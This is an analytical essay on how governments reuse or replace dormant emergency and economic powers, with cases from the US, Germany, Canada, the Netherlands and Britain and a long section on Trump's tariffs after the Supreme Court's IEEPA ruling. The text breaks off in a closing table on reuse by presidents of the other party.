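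Michigan and others challenged the Campbell order and won on September 11, 2026, in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The D.C. Circuit judges held that the power covers only a risk of substantial harm that needs immediate action by the department rather than the states. They observed that governments had previously used it for short-term crises, not to replace the states' long-term planning. They warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

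The ruling has so far changed little in practice. Greene (2026), in *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power*, notes that it set aside only the first Campbell order and did not require the plant to close. That order had expired more than a year earlier. The department renewed its order for the Washington plant on the day of the ruling, and by the end of November it had renewed the orders for all seven plants. The current Campbell order runs to February 12, 2027. The court took 16 months to review a 90-day order, and review that slow cannot do much to slow the power's reuse, though the ruling's reasoning may help challengers in the remaining cases.

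Electricity customers bear most of the cost. Utility Dive reports that the Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes the orders, estimated that they had added more than $280 million to bills in ten months. Because the money does not come from the department's budget, officials have little financial reason to stop issuing the orders.

### Russian energy companies in Germany

Germany's 1975 energy security law, passed after the 1973 oil crisis, let the government ration energy but did not let it put companies under trusteeship. The Bundestag, the German parliament, added that power in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The government used it later that year to take control of Russian-owned companies, so the case is not the revival of a power nearly half a century old.

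The economy ministry had already used foreign trade law in April to put Gazprom Germania, the Russian gas company's German business, under the control of the federal network regulator. It acted after an opaque attempt to transfer the company to new owners. In June it changed the legal basis for the trusteeship to the new provision in the energy security law. About three months later, on September 16, it applied the same provision to Rosneft's German subsidiaries, which held stakes in three refineries, including the one at Schwedt that supplies much of Berlin's fuel.

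Under the counting rules, the trusteeship power dates from 2022, because parliament changed whom the law could reach. Germany is therefore an example of a government quickly using a new power twice in one crisis, which is little evidence about old powers. The government did, however, use the amended law for other purposes that year, including rules that limited heating in public offices to 19 degrees.

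Germany had to lend Gazprom Germania billions of euros to keep it trading, and took full ownership that November. Rosneft sued over its own trusteeship, but the Federal Administrative Court upheld it in March 2023, and the ministry repeatedly renewed it for six months at a time. No third company is known to have been placed under trusteeship, probably because Gazprom and Rosneft owned most of the Russian energy business in Germany that was worth controlling.

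### Iraqi government assets

In October 2001, Congress amended IEEPA to let the president confiscate foreign property, but only from countries, organisations or people involved in armed hostilities against the United States or in an attack on it. President George W. Bush used this power on March 20, 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, to confiscate about $1.7 billion of Iraqi government money that American banks had held frozen since 1990. The occupation authorities spent the money on Iraqi salaries and reconstruction.

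That August, Bush also authorised the Treasury to confiscate property of former Iraqi officials. This order delegated the power and served the same purpose as the first use, so it does not count as a reuse. No later confiscation under the provision is known, so the wait for a reuse is more than 23 years so far. Presidents declared dozens of IEEPA emergencies over the same period, which shows that a statute can be used often without every power in it being used often.

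The main obstacle to using the power again is that it requires armed hostilities or an attack. After 2022, many people in Washington wanted to confiscate Russian state assets for Ukraine, but the United States was not fighting Russia. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law to allow this. The 2026 war with Iran seems to have met the condition again, yet no confiscation order is known, possibly because victims of terrorism with court judgments already claim much of the Iranian property in the United States.

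### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which governments had used in both world wars and against Quebec separatists in 1970. The new act set stricter conditions and required a public inquiry after any use. It went unused for 34 years. In April 2020 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau asked the provinces about invoking it for COVID-19, but the premiers opposed the idea.

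On February 14, 2022, Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency over the "Freedom Convoy", in which truck drivers and others protesting pandemic rules had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order and told them to share customer information with the police and intelligence services. Police cleared Ottawa within days, and the government revoked the emergency on February 23.

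The public inquiry found in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for invoking the Emergencies Act, though its commissioner called the decision a close one. In 2024 a Federal Court judge disagreed, in a ruling that covered four lawsuits (Mach, *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*, 2026). The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed every appeal on January 16, 2026. It also found that the information-sharing and account-freezing scheme breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure (JURIST, *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable*, 2026).

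The ruling leaves the act in place. Bronskill (2026), reporting for The Canadian Press, quoted a speaker at a news conference that day who said a government "could still try to abuse it" but would now face a precedent. No second use is known in the nearly five years since the first, even during the record wildfires of 2023. That interval is already longer than the 47 months between the first and second IEEPA emergencies.

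### The Dutch order on Nexperia

The Dutch Goods Availability Act had been in force for 73 years when the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, first used it. He applied it to Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. His order of September 30, 2025, barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

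Karremans gave his reasons in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He wrote that Nexperia's chief executive was moving equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company he controlled, and that Nexperia's European chip production would soon have disappeared. The order let Karremans block harmful decisions, but he rejected reports that the state had taken over Nexperia.

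China responded within four days by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, where the company did much of its packaging and testing. Some customers ran short of chips and had to halt production. On November 19, after talks with Beijing and signs that chips were moving again, Karremans suspended the order. The only requirement he kept was that Nexperia tell him when it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

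The minister was able to suspend it partly because an Amsterdam court had separately removed the chief executive and placed almost all of Nexperia's shares under a trustee's management. In the lower house of parliament, a Volt party member asked whether the 1952 act would have been enough without the court. That question matters for judging the act's usefulness because the court's measures lasted longer. They were still in force in August 2026, according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times (*China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*, 2026).

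In the dispute, Nexperia, the company the minister meant to protect, lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech has said it may bring a claim under an investment treaty.

When asked whether it would now use the act more often, the government called it "an exceptional measure" for cases where nothing else can protect critical interests (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025*, 2025). No second use is known, but only 14 months have passed since the first. The government has shown more interest in new powers. NL Times' *New law will let Dutch gov't force companies to produce for defense* (2026) describes a planned law that would let ministers compel a few companies to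 make military equipment in an emergency and requisition their stocks.

### Why Britain did not use its emergency law for COVID-19

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. It replaced a 1920 law under which governments had declared 12 states of emergency, all over strikes, the last in 1973. Although a pandemic is one of the clearest occasions for such a power, ministers did not use Part 2 in March 2020. They instead locked down England under a public health act from 1984 and put a new Coronavirus Act through Parliament in less than a week.

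Part of the reason was legal, because ministers can use the 2004 act only if the need is urgent and existing law might be too slow or too weak. The 1984 act already allowed restrictions on movement and gatherings, and Parliament was sitting and willing to pass more. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the problem might not qualify as an emergency under the 2004 act because the government had known about it early enough to legislate in other ways. Ministers therefore risked losing in court if they used the act.

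The 2004 act also gave Parliament more control. Emergency regulations made under it lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days even if approved. Parliament can also amend them. Under the 1984 act, ministers could impose a lockdown and wait up to 28 days, excluding recesses, for a vote, and Parliament could only accept or reject the rules. Ministers who expected restrictions to last for months had good reason to prefer the older law.

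A British government with a Commons majority seldom needs a dormant emergency power to act quickly. In April 2025, the government recalled Parliament on a Saturday and that same day obtained a new law to control British Steel's Scunthorpe works. US presidents can rarely count on Congress to act so quickly, which is one reason to be careful about applying British experience to American powers.

### What the reused powers had in common

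Retaliation may affect whether a power is reused more than cost to the government does. The Dutch minister suspended his order while China was restricting chip exports, whereas Michigan could only sue over the American orders to keep power plants open. Low cost to the government could explain why American officials reused that power, since customers paid, but Germany used trusteeship again even though the first one had required billions of euros in loans. No president has repeated the confiscation of Iraqi assets, although it brought the US government money.

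Court defeats don't reliably predict whether a power will be reused either. The Energy Department lost over Campbell but kept renewing its orders. Canada's government had already gone almost two years without using the Emergencies Act again before any court ruled against it, so the rulings cannot explain that part of the wait, though they may deter future governments. A defeat can also lead a government to use a different power, as when Trump turned to a previously unused 1974 tariff law in February 2026.

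The explanation that governments reuse a power when the need for it lasts fits the record better. Germany's energy crisis continued after the first trusteeship, and the Trump administration wanted to stop coal plants from closing for as long as their owners planned to close them. In Canada, the blockades ended within days. In the Netherlands, Karremans said that the public interests at stake were as important as before, but the court's measures already protected them.

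This reasoning could be circular, because the easiest evidence that a government still sees a need for a power is that it keeps using it. For forecasting, "need" has to mean a goal that officials still hold and cannot easily reach by other means, whether or not a court would agree that there is an emergency. The D.C. Circuit, for example, did not accept that Campbell's planned retirement was an emergency.

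The number of similar targets left after a power's first use is a better guide to reuse than the number of targets in that first use. The Campbell, Gazprom and Nexperia orders each concerned one business, while Canada's measures reached many protesters and their banks. After the Campbell order, dozens of ageing American power plants still had planned retirement dates, and after the Gazprom order, Rosneft remained as a similar target. The Netherlands had no other obvious company like Nexperia. An observer can apply this test before any reuse happens. In May 2025, for example, anyone could have looked up which coal plants were due to close by the end of the year.

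## When a court blocks a power: tariffs and their substitutes

Substitution means using a different legal power for the same purpose after a court blocks the first one or it expires. Tariffs are the clearest example. Since February 2025, Trump has imposed tariffs by order under one law after another. When the Supreme Court ruled against the broadest of these tariffs in February 2026, he announced a replacement the same day.

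The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, and the government conceded in that case that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. Every presidential tariff therefore depends on a statute.

### Nixon's import surcharge

In August 1971 President Richard Nixon put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports. His proclamation cited the Tariff Act of 1930 and the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Government lawyers defended the surcharge under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 only after importers sued. An appeals court accepted that defence in 1975, more than three years after the surcharge had ended. The surcharge counts among the 1917 act's eleven peacetime purposes only because of this later argument.

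As the Supreme Court noted in 2026, no president other than Nixon relied on the 1917 act for tariffs, and his were modest. They lasted less than five months, applied only to goods on which the United States had earlier granted tariff concessions, and never exceeded rates that Congress had authorised. After exceptions, the effective surcharge was 4.8 per cent.

Congress then explicitly authorized this kind of measure. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose a surcharge of up to 15 per cent to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. The surcharge ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it. No president used section 122 for half a century.

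### National security tariffs

Presidents first used Section 232 of the 1962 trade law to restrict oil imports. Gerald Ford used it to charge licence fees on imported oil, and the Supreme Court upheld the fees in 1976. Jimmy Carter used it to stop oil imports from Iran in 1979, and Ronald Reagan did the same to Libya in 1982. No president restricted imports under it again until March 2018, when Donald Trump put tariffs on steel and aluminium. That 36-year gap makes the power dormant by the ten-year test.

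The revival was slow to spread. Trump's first administration investigated car imports but imposed no tariffs on them, and Biden added no new industries. Cars came next, in March 2025, seven years after steel, and Trump had added copper, lumber and trucks by October. *From IEEPA to Section 122* (Angeles and Fritz, 2026) lists the goods covered by February 2026 as steel, aluminium, copper, lumber, automobiles and certain other motor vehicles. Investigations of robotics, wind turbines, drones and pharmaceuticals were under way.

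Section 232 is inconvenient for a president who wants tariffs on everything, because the Commerce Department must investigate each type of product separately.

### Tariffs under IEEPA

IEEPA requires no such investigation. On February 1, 2025, Trump became the first president to use it for tariffs. He cited drug trafficking and imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 per cent on most goods from China. Sixty days later, on April 2, he cited trade deficits and extended the tariffs to almost every country, at a minimum of 10 per cent.

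He could also change the rates at will. Within days of announcing a 34 per cent rate on Chinese goods, he raised it to 84 per cent, and the next day to 125 per cent.

Small businesses and a group of states sued. The Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court, ruled for them in May 2025, and an appeals court largely agreed. But the lower courts paused their own rulings, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so importers kept paying the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided the case, almost nine months after the first ruling.

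### Learning Resources v. Trump

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, gave three main reasons for rejecting that reading:

- IEEPA has a long list of specific powers, such as blocking and prohibiting transactions, but does not mention tariffs or duties.
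- A tariff is a tax, and the government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can regulate the trading of securities but cannot tax it.
- IEEPA covers exports as well as imports. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of the act would be unconstitutional.

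Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorisation from Congress when it claims a power of great economic or political significance from vague wording. Courts are especially suspicious when the wording comes from an old law that nobody has used that way before. In 2023 the Court used similar reasoning to stop Biden from cancelling $430 billion of student debt under an emergency law.

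Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Chief Justice Roberts in applying the major questions doctrine to the tariffs. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a dissent joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. By his count, six of the nine justices would not apply it there.

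Despite that split, all six justices in the majority joined a passage that treats the lack of earlier tariffs under IEEPA as "strong evidence" that the power does not exist. A long period without use can therefore count against a president who uses an old foreign-affairs law in a new way, even in a court that doesn't apply the doctrine.

There are two limits to this. First, the Court was considering a kind of action that IEEPA does not mention. A president who uses an express power for the first time is in a stronger position, because the statute does mention the action. Second, Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine may have less force where the president has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. The tariff ruling is therefore a weaker guide to disputes over military procurement than to disputes over trade.

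### The replacements

Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling would not greatly restrict presidential tariffs and listed five other laws a president could use. Trump was already using one of them, section 232, and within about five months he had turned to three more.

Hours after the ruling, Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs and announced a 10 per cent tariff under section 122 on goods from all countries, with exemptions for many products. It was the first use of section 122, according to the law firm Covington. The new tariff took effect on February 24, the day customs officers stopped collecting the old ones. Trump said he would raise the rate to 15 per cent, the legal maximum, but it was still 10 per cent in July.

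In May the Court of International Trade ruled two to one that these tariffs were also illegal. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the court found that Trump had not identified the kind of balance-of-payments deficit the law requires. His proclamation had cited, among other things, a $1.2 trillion deficit in goods trade. The ruling was paused during the appeal, and the tariffs stayed in effect until they expired on July 24. Angeles and Fritz had pointed out that Trump could, in theory, let the tariffs lapse and then restart them for another 150 days, but he used a different law instead.

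**Section 338** of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows tariffs of up to 50 per cent on a country that treats American goods worse than those of other countries. Harrell and Hillman (2026), in *Prospective Legal Challenges to Trump's Section 338 Tariffs Against Canada*, write that few trade lawyers even knew it was still in force. On July 20, 2026, Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under it, with a 50 per cent rate on about $20 billion of annual imports from Canada. Harrell and Hillman expected legal challenges to narrow the tariffs, if not end them.

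Canada retaliated with its own tariffs. Before the November midterm elections, the administration announced that it would ease the tariffs in nine product categories (Almazora, 2026, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*). Section 338 only partly replaced IEEPA, because Trump used it in a dispute with one country and not to rebuild the global tariff.

**Section 301.** The main replacement was section 301 of the 1974 act, which Trump had used in 2018 to impose tariffs on China over forced technology transfers. In July 2026, as the section 122 tariffs expired, he used it to impose tariffs of 10 and 12.5 per cent on 60 trading partners that he accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. (*Reason* counts 86 economies, which matches if the European Union's 27 members are counted separately.)

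This use of the power was new in its purpose and reach, though the power had not been dormant. The trading partners involved account for 99 per cent of American imports, according to ABC News' *Trump administration races to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Lawyers who had fought the earlier tariffs sued at once. One group called the forced-labour issue "simply a pretext" for restoring the global tariffs, and argued that this use of section 301 also violates the major questions doctrine. Section 301 explicitly mentions duties, so the challengers cannot rely on the textual argument that defeated the IEEPA tariffs. They also argue that the government barely explained how each country had fallen short or how that harmed American commerce. The Court of International Trade heard the case on September 30. By then, the challengers included four small businesses and 25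 Democratic-led states (Knauth 2026, *US trade court to weigh challenge to Trump's forced labor tariffs*). No ruling was known by early December.

In late November the administration proposed a second set of section 301 tariffs, this time over excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) gives the proposed rates:

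| Economy | Proposed rate |
|---|---|
| China | 20%, on top of at least some existing duties |
| Vietnam | 20% with a trade agreement, up to 35% without |
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Thailand, Bangladesh, Malaysia | 18% |
| India | 17% with a trade agreement, up to 25% without |
| EU, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland | 15% |
| Singapore | 10% |

For every economy except China, these duties would not be added to existing ones such as the forced-labour tariffs. They first require public comments and a hearing, and may not take effect until January 2027. Until they take effect, they are a proposal and do not count as a reuse.

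The next table gives the dates for each power, with open cases censored at December 5, 2026.

| Power | First or novel use | Next separate use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232, after its revival | March 2018, steel and aluminium | March 2025, cars | 7 years |
| IEEPA, for tariffs | February 1, 2025 | April 2, 2025 | 60 days |
| Section 122 | February 20, 2026 | none; expired July 24, 2026 | at least 9 months |
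| Section 338 | July 20, 2026 | none known | at least 4 months |
| Section 301, for global tariffs | July 2026 | none in force; second set proposed in November 2026 | at least 4 months |

The longest and shortest completed gaps both involve Trump, so his enthusiasm for tariffs cannot explain the difference. Procedure may explain part of it, since section 232 requires an investigation of each product, while IEEPA required only a declaration. The change of administration in 2021 also matters, because Biden showed little interest in extending section 232.

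### Attempts by Congress to end emergencies

Congress had tried to end some of the IEEPA tariffs before the Supreme Court ended them. The president can veto a resolution that ends an emergency, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The first test came in 2019, when Trump declared a national emergency to fund a border wall. The House voted to end it in February and the Senate in March, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two-thirds required. Congress passed a second resolution in September, and he vetoed that one too.

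Congress has ended a national emergency once, in April 2023, when Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency about a month before he had planned to end it himself. No national emergency has ended over a president's objection.

In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. In October it passed resolutions against the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada, Brazil and most of the world. House leaders blocked votes for months by adopting rules that paused the deadlines in the National Emergencies Act. When those rules lapsed, the House voted 219 to 211 on February 11, 2026, to end the Canadian emergency. Both chambers had now voted against the Canadian tariffs, but neither majority was close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Supreme Court struck the tariffs down nine days after the House vote.

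To stop tariffs under IEEPA, Congress had to pass a resolution and probably override a veto. Tariffs under section 122 end after 150 days unless Congress extends them. The Associated Press reported in July that lawmakers were unlikely to do so this close to an election, with voters unhappy about the cost of living. The section 122 tariffs ended when the 150 days ran out, whereas repeated votes had failed to stop the IEEPA tariffs. However, Trump had another law ready when they expired.

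The Supreme Court's ruling blocked one use of IEEPA but left the emergencies in effect. Trump continued to rely on the law for a closely related measure, suspending the duty-free treatment of low-value parcels. The Court of International Trade later upheld that suspension, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*.

### How much the ruling changed

One reading of these events is that courts can block the use of a power but can't stop the policy behind it. The first replacement supports this reading, since the administration moved much of the same tariff system to a new legal basis within hours. Angeles and Fritz compared the lists of exempt products and found that all 1,109 exemptions outside aviation in the section 122 order had already applied under IEEPA.

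The average tariff rate was above 14 per cent before the ruling and 12 per cent in November 2026, according to Tax Foundation figures in Rainey (2026), *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*. The foundation's Erica York expects the next round of tariffs to bring it back close to the earlier level. However, these averages overstate how much of the IEEPA programme survived, because they include the section 232 tariffs, which the case did not concern.

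On the other reading, courts make a policy slower, narrower and costlier. The evidence that they slow it down is strong. Under IEEPA, Trump more than tripled the rate on Chinese goods in about a week. Under section 301, the administration proposed the forced-labour tariffs around the beginning of June, according to the Atlantic Council's *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?* (2026), and imposed them in late July. It proposed the excess-capacity tariffs only after an eight-month investigation.

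Trump also lost, at least for a time, the individual country rates he had used as leverage in trade talks. Section 122 generally requires the same rate for every country, so a flat 10 per cent replaced them. India's rate under IEEPA, for example, had been 18 per cent. Individual rates would return with the November proposals, more than nine months after the ruling, but the administration has said they will not exceed the limits in its existing trade deals.

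Monthly tariff revenue peaked at $31.4 billion in October 2025 and fell 30 per cent to $22 billion in March and April 2026. The government then began refunding the illegal tariffs, and in June it paid out $25.6 billion more than it collected. Customs officials later cleared nearly 16 million more imports for refunds in just over two weeks, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*.

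The second reading is better, with one qualification. Importers still pay most of what they paid before the ruling, but Trump lost the ability to set any rate on any country overnight, which made the IEEPA tariffs so useful as a threat. However, Section 301 has no maximum rate, and its tariffs last four years and can be renewed. If the courts uphold the forced-labour tariffs, his trade policy will rest on firmer legal ground than it did in 2025.

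Delay also weakened the effect of the court rulings. After the first ruling against each set of tariffs, the IEEPA tariffs stayed in force for almost nine months and the section 122 tariffs remained until they expired. A government that expects to lose can use that time to prepare tariffs under another law. Refunds repay importers for the illegal tariffs, but they cannot undo the trade deals that other countries made under pressure from those tariffs.

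Tariffs may be unusually easy to reimpose under another law, because Congress had left so many tariff laws in force. Biden had fewer options after he lost the student debt case in 2023. He announced a new plan under a different law on the day of the ruling, as Trump did in 2026, but that law required a long rule-making process. Biden withdrew the plan in December 2024, before it took effect.

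## Whether one use causes the next

Trump imposed tariffs under five different laws between February 2025 and July 2026, presumably because he wanted tariffs. His officials saved work by copying most of the exemptions from the IEEPA tariffs into their replacement, but that was hardly why he replaced them. Other clusters of uses are harder to explain. The Energy Department ordered one power plant to stay open in May 2025 and a second a week later. The first order may have made the second easier to issue, because officials had a text to copy. Or the department may have issued both orders because the president wanted ageing power plants to keep running.

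A common cause can make uses cluster even if no use affects the next. Suppose half of all presidents are willing to use a certain power and do so in 50 per cent of years, while the other half are reluctant and do so in 10 per cent. An observer who cannot tell which kind of president is in office sees the power used this year. If the same president stays, the chance of another use next year is

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 43 per cent.

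After a year without a use, the chance of a use is only 24 per cent. It is higher after a year with a use because a use is evidence that the president is willing. Likewise, differences in how useful powers are could explain why used powers in the Brennan Center's catalogue were more likely to be used again than unused powers were to be used for the first time.

### How a first use could make the next one easier

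The causal explanation has four premises. One is that a first use leaves behind staff and procedures. The economic historian Robert Higgs gives several American examples in *Crisis and Leviathan* (2012, first published in 1987). When President Franklin Roosevelt set up a National War Labor Board in January 1942, he modelled it on a board from the First World War. Officials with New Deal experience also helped the government introduce wartime economic controls faster. But experience alone is not enough to cause reuse. The Treasury confiscated Iraqi assets in 2003 and presumably still knows how, yet no president is known to have used that power since.

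Another premise is that government lawyers can build on earlier uses. If an emergency is still in force, a later president can rely on it without declaring a new one. Canaparo and Larkin note that Obama relied on Bush's September 11 declaration to get around spending limits on a naval base in Bahrain, and that Biden relied on Trump's COVID-19 declaration for his student debt plan.

A past use can also suggest a method. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* describes a hypothetical president who bans imports of petrol cars by the same legal route as Trump's tariffs, which would have been open if the Supreme Court had upheld the tariffs. Goitein writes that Trump's 2019 border wall emergency had left "the seal broken" by the time Biden tried to cancel student debt, but Biden used a different power, so this was not a reuse. Both presidents also acted after Congress had refused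 them what they wanted, so their actions had a cause in common.

The third premise is that courts treat a long, unopposed practice as evidence of authority. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but wrote that a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" could inform the meaning of the president's constitutional power, if Congress had long known of it and nobody had questioned it. He found only three comparable seizures, all from 1941, and considered them too isolated to establish such a practice. He contrasted them with an earlier case in which presidents had withdrawn public land from private claims 252 times over 80 years.

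The Court relied on this reasoning in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a case about the settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. President Ronald Reagan had suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran so that an international tribunal could hear the claims. The justices found that IEEPA did not authorise the suspension but upheld it, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. Presidents had made at least ten since 1952.

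A single use gives the government little help in court until more uses follow without objection. The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* recounts that government lawyers cited Nixon's import surcharge in defence of Trump's tariffs. They also argued that IEEPA had inherited a tariff power from the Trading with the Enemy Act. The Court dismissed this as an "attenuated chain" of inferences, according to *Learning Resources v. Trump and Trump v. V.O.S. Selections*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which had filed a brief against the tariffs. Opponents therefore have good reason to sue early, even over a small order.

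The last premise is that people who benefit from one use of a power lobby for more. Higgs reports that 100 firms received two-thirds of American war business in the Second World War, and that defence contractors became a powerful lobby. This premise fits powers that bring companies money or orders better than powers that restrict trade. When the Commerce Department puts a foreign company on the Entity List, the company's American suppliers lose sales and have reason to oppose the next listing.

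### The ratchet thesis and its critics

Higgs's broader argument is that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its former size. He calls this a ratchet effect. In an essay for Econlib, an online economics library, he adds that wartime powers left traces in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and that these encouraged governments to use similar measures in peacetime. The essay includes figures for government spending as a percentage of GDP:

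| Country | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 64.1 |
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 32.4 |

The early figures support Higgs. From 1913 to 1920 the share doubled in Britain but hardly changed in Sweden, which stayed out of the First World War. The later figures are a problem for any theory based mainly on war, because Sweden was neutral in both world wars and ended up with the highest spending of the three. Higgs accepts that other forces mattered, including urbanisation, wider voting rights and incomes that were easier to tax.

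Higgs also does not think a crisis is enough, and his own theory includes a president who is willing to act. In the depression of the 1890s, unemployment reached 18 per cent, yet President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he believed the Constitution left it to local governments and private charity.

In *Accommodating emergencies*, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003) more directly attack ratchet theories, which claim that each emergency permanently shifts constitutional power to the executive. They object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets executive power rise but stops it from falling. They add that the theories only work if people keep agreeing to emergency measures without foreseeing that the measures will last. Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and they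 point out that individual rights may have expanded over the same period.

The first objection is weaker for statutory powers, where the president's veto provides a mechanism by making a power much easier to grant than to take back. The objection about long-term causes is harder to answer. Sanctions, for example, could have become more common because so much of the world's trade and finance passes through American banks, regardless of what Carter did in 1979.

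The legal scholar Mark Tushnet responded to Posner and Vermeule's article in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004). In their reply, *Emergencies and political change*, they conceded that emergencies can "enlarge the scope of the politically possible" but stressed that the results are sometimes good.

*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, a newer study of American state regulations, reports that COVID-19 restrictions grew by 0.41 per cent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 per cent between 2020 and 2021, mostly in Democratic states. This is weak evidence of a ratchet because the pandemic was not over in 2021. The party difference suggests that state governments' willingness to impose restrictions mattered.

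The ratchet thesis also concerns laws and agencies more than individual uses. Because Congress had kept the 1917 act in force, Roosevelt could have closed the banks in 1933 even if President Woodrow Wilson had never used it.

### When governments declare emergencies

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied emergencies across many countries. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* explains how they built an index of emergency powers from the text of 351 past and present constitutions. One part of the index measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the other measures how much power it gains by doing so, for example to dissolve parliament, censor the media or expropriate property.

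*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Governments that could declare one more easily did so more often after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. Emergencies over turmoil were more likely during an economic crisis. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) used data on 79 countries and found that terrorist attacks made a declaration more likely. Election years made it less likely, perhaps because governments expected voters to dislike it.

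By May 10, 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency over the pandemic. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) compared governments that faced this same threat at almost the same time. They followed 158 countries day by day until each declared an emergency or the study period ended, and used a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Governments that stood to gain more power were much more likely to declare an emergency, while the ease of declaring one made no clear difference.

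In every version of Bjørnskov and Voigt's model, more recorded infections significantly raised the chance of a declaration. They therefore overstate their results when they conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that governments used decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency. Among democracies whose constitutions offered little extra power in an emergency, 79 per cent of those with weak decree powers declared one, compared with 41 per cent of those with strong decree powers. India and Argentina both relied on decrees. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that earlier governments in both countries had abused emergency powers so badly that a formal declaration had become very unpopular. If so, the earlier uses made the next one politically harder, which is the opposite of what the causal explanation predicts.

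Bjørnskov and Voigt's most direct test of the ratchet, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), covers 850 emergencies. It measures how long civil liberties and institutional quality took to return to their earlier levels. Many countries recovered very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and some countries may never recover. A ratchet therefore seems to operate in some places, but not as a general rule.

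Even a strong correlation does not establish the cause. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examines 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The state of emergency may have caused the erosion, or a severe crisis may have caused both.

These studies apply only loosely to American economic powers, because the index leaves out statutory powers such as IEEPA's. They do not estimate whether one declaration makes another more likely, but they do show that lasting features of a country, such as its constitution, affect how often its government declares emergencies. Some governments will therefore declare many emergencies even if no declaration leads to the next.

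### Observations that would separate the explanations

Reuse by a president of the other party is useful evidence because it rules out one president's enthusiasm as the common cause. The cases already described give mixed results:

| First or novel use | President | What the next president of the other party did |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, 1979 | Carter | Reagan declared a separate emergency after almost 33 months in office |
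| Foreign direct product rule against one company, 2020 | Trump | Biden's administration applied the rule to Russia after 13 months |
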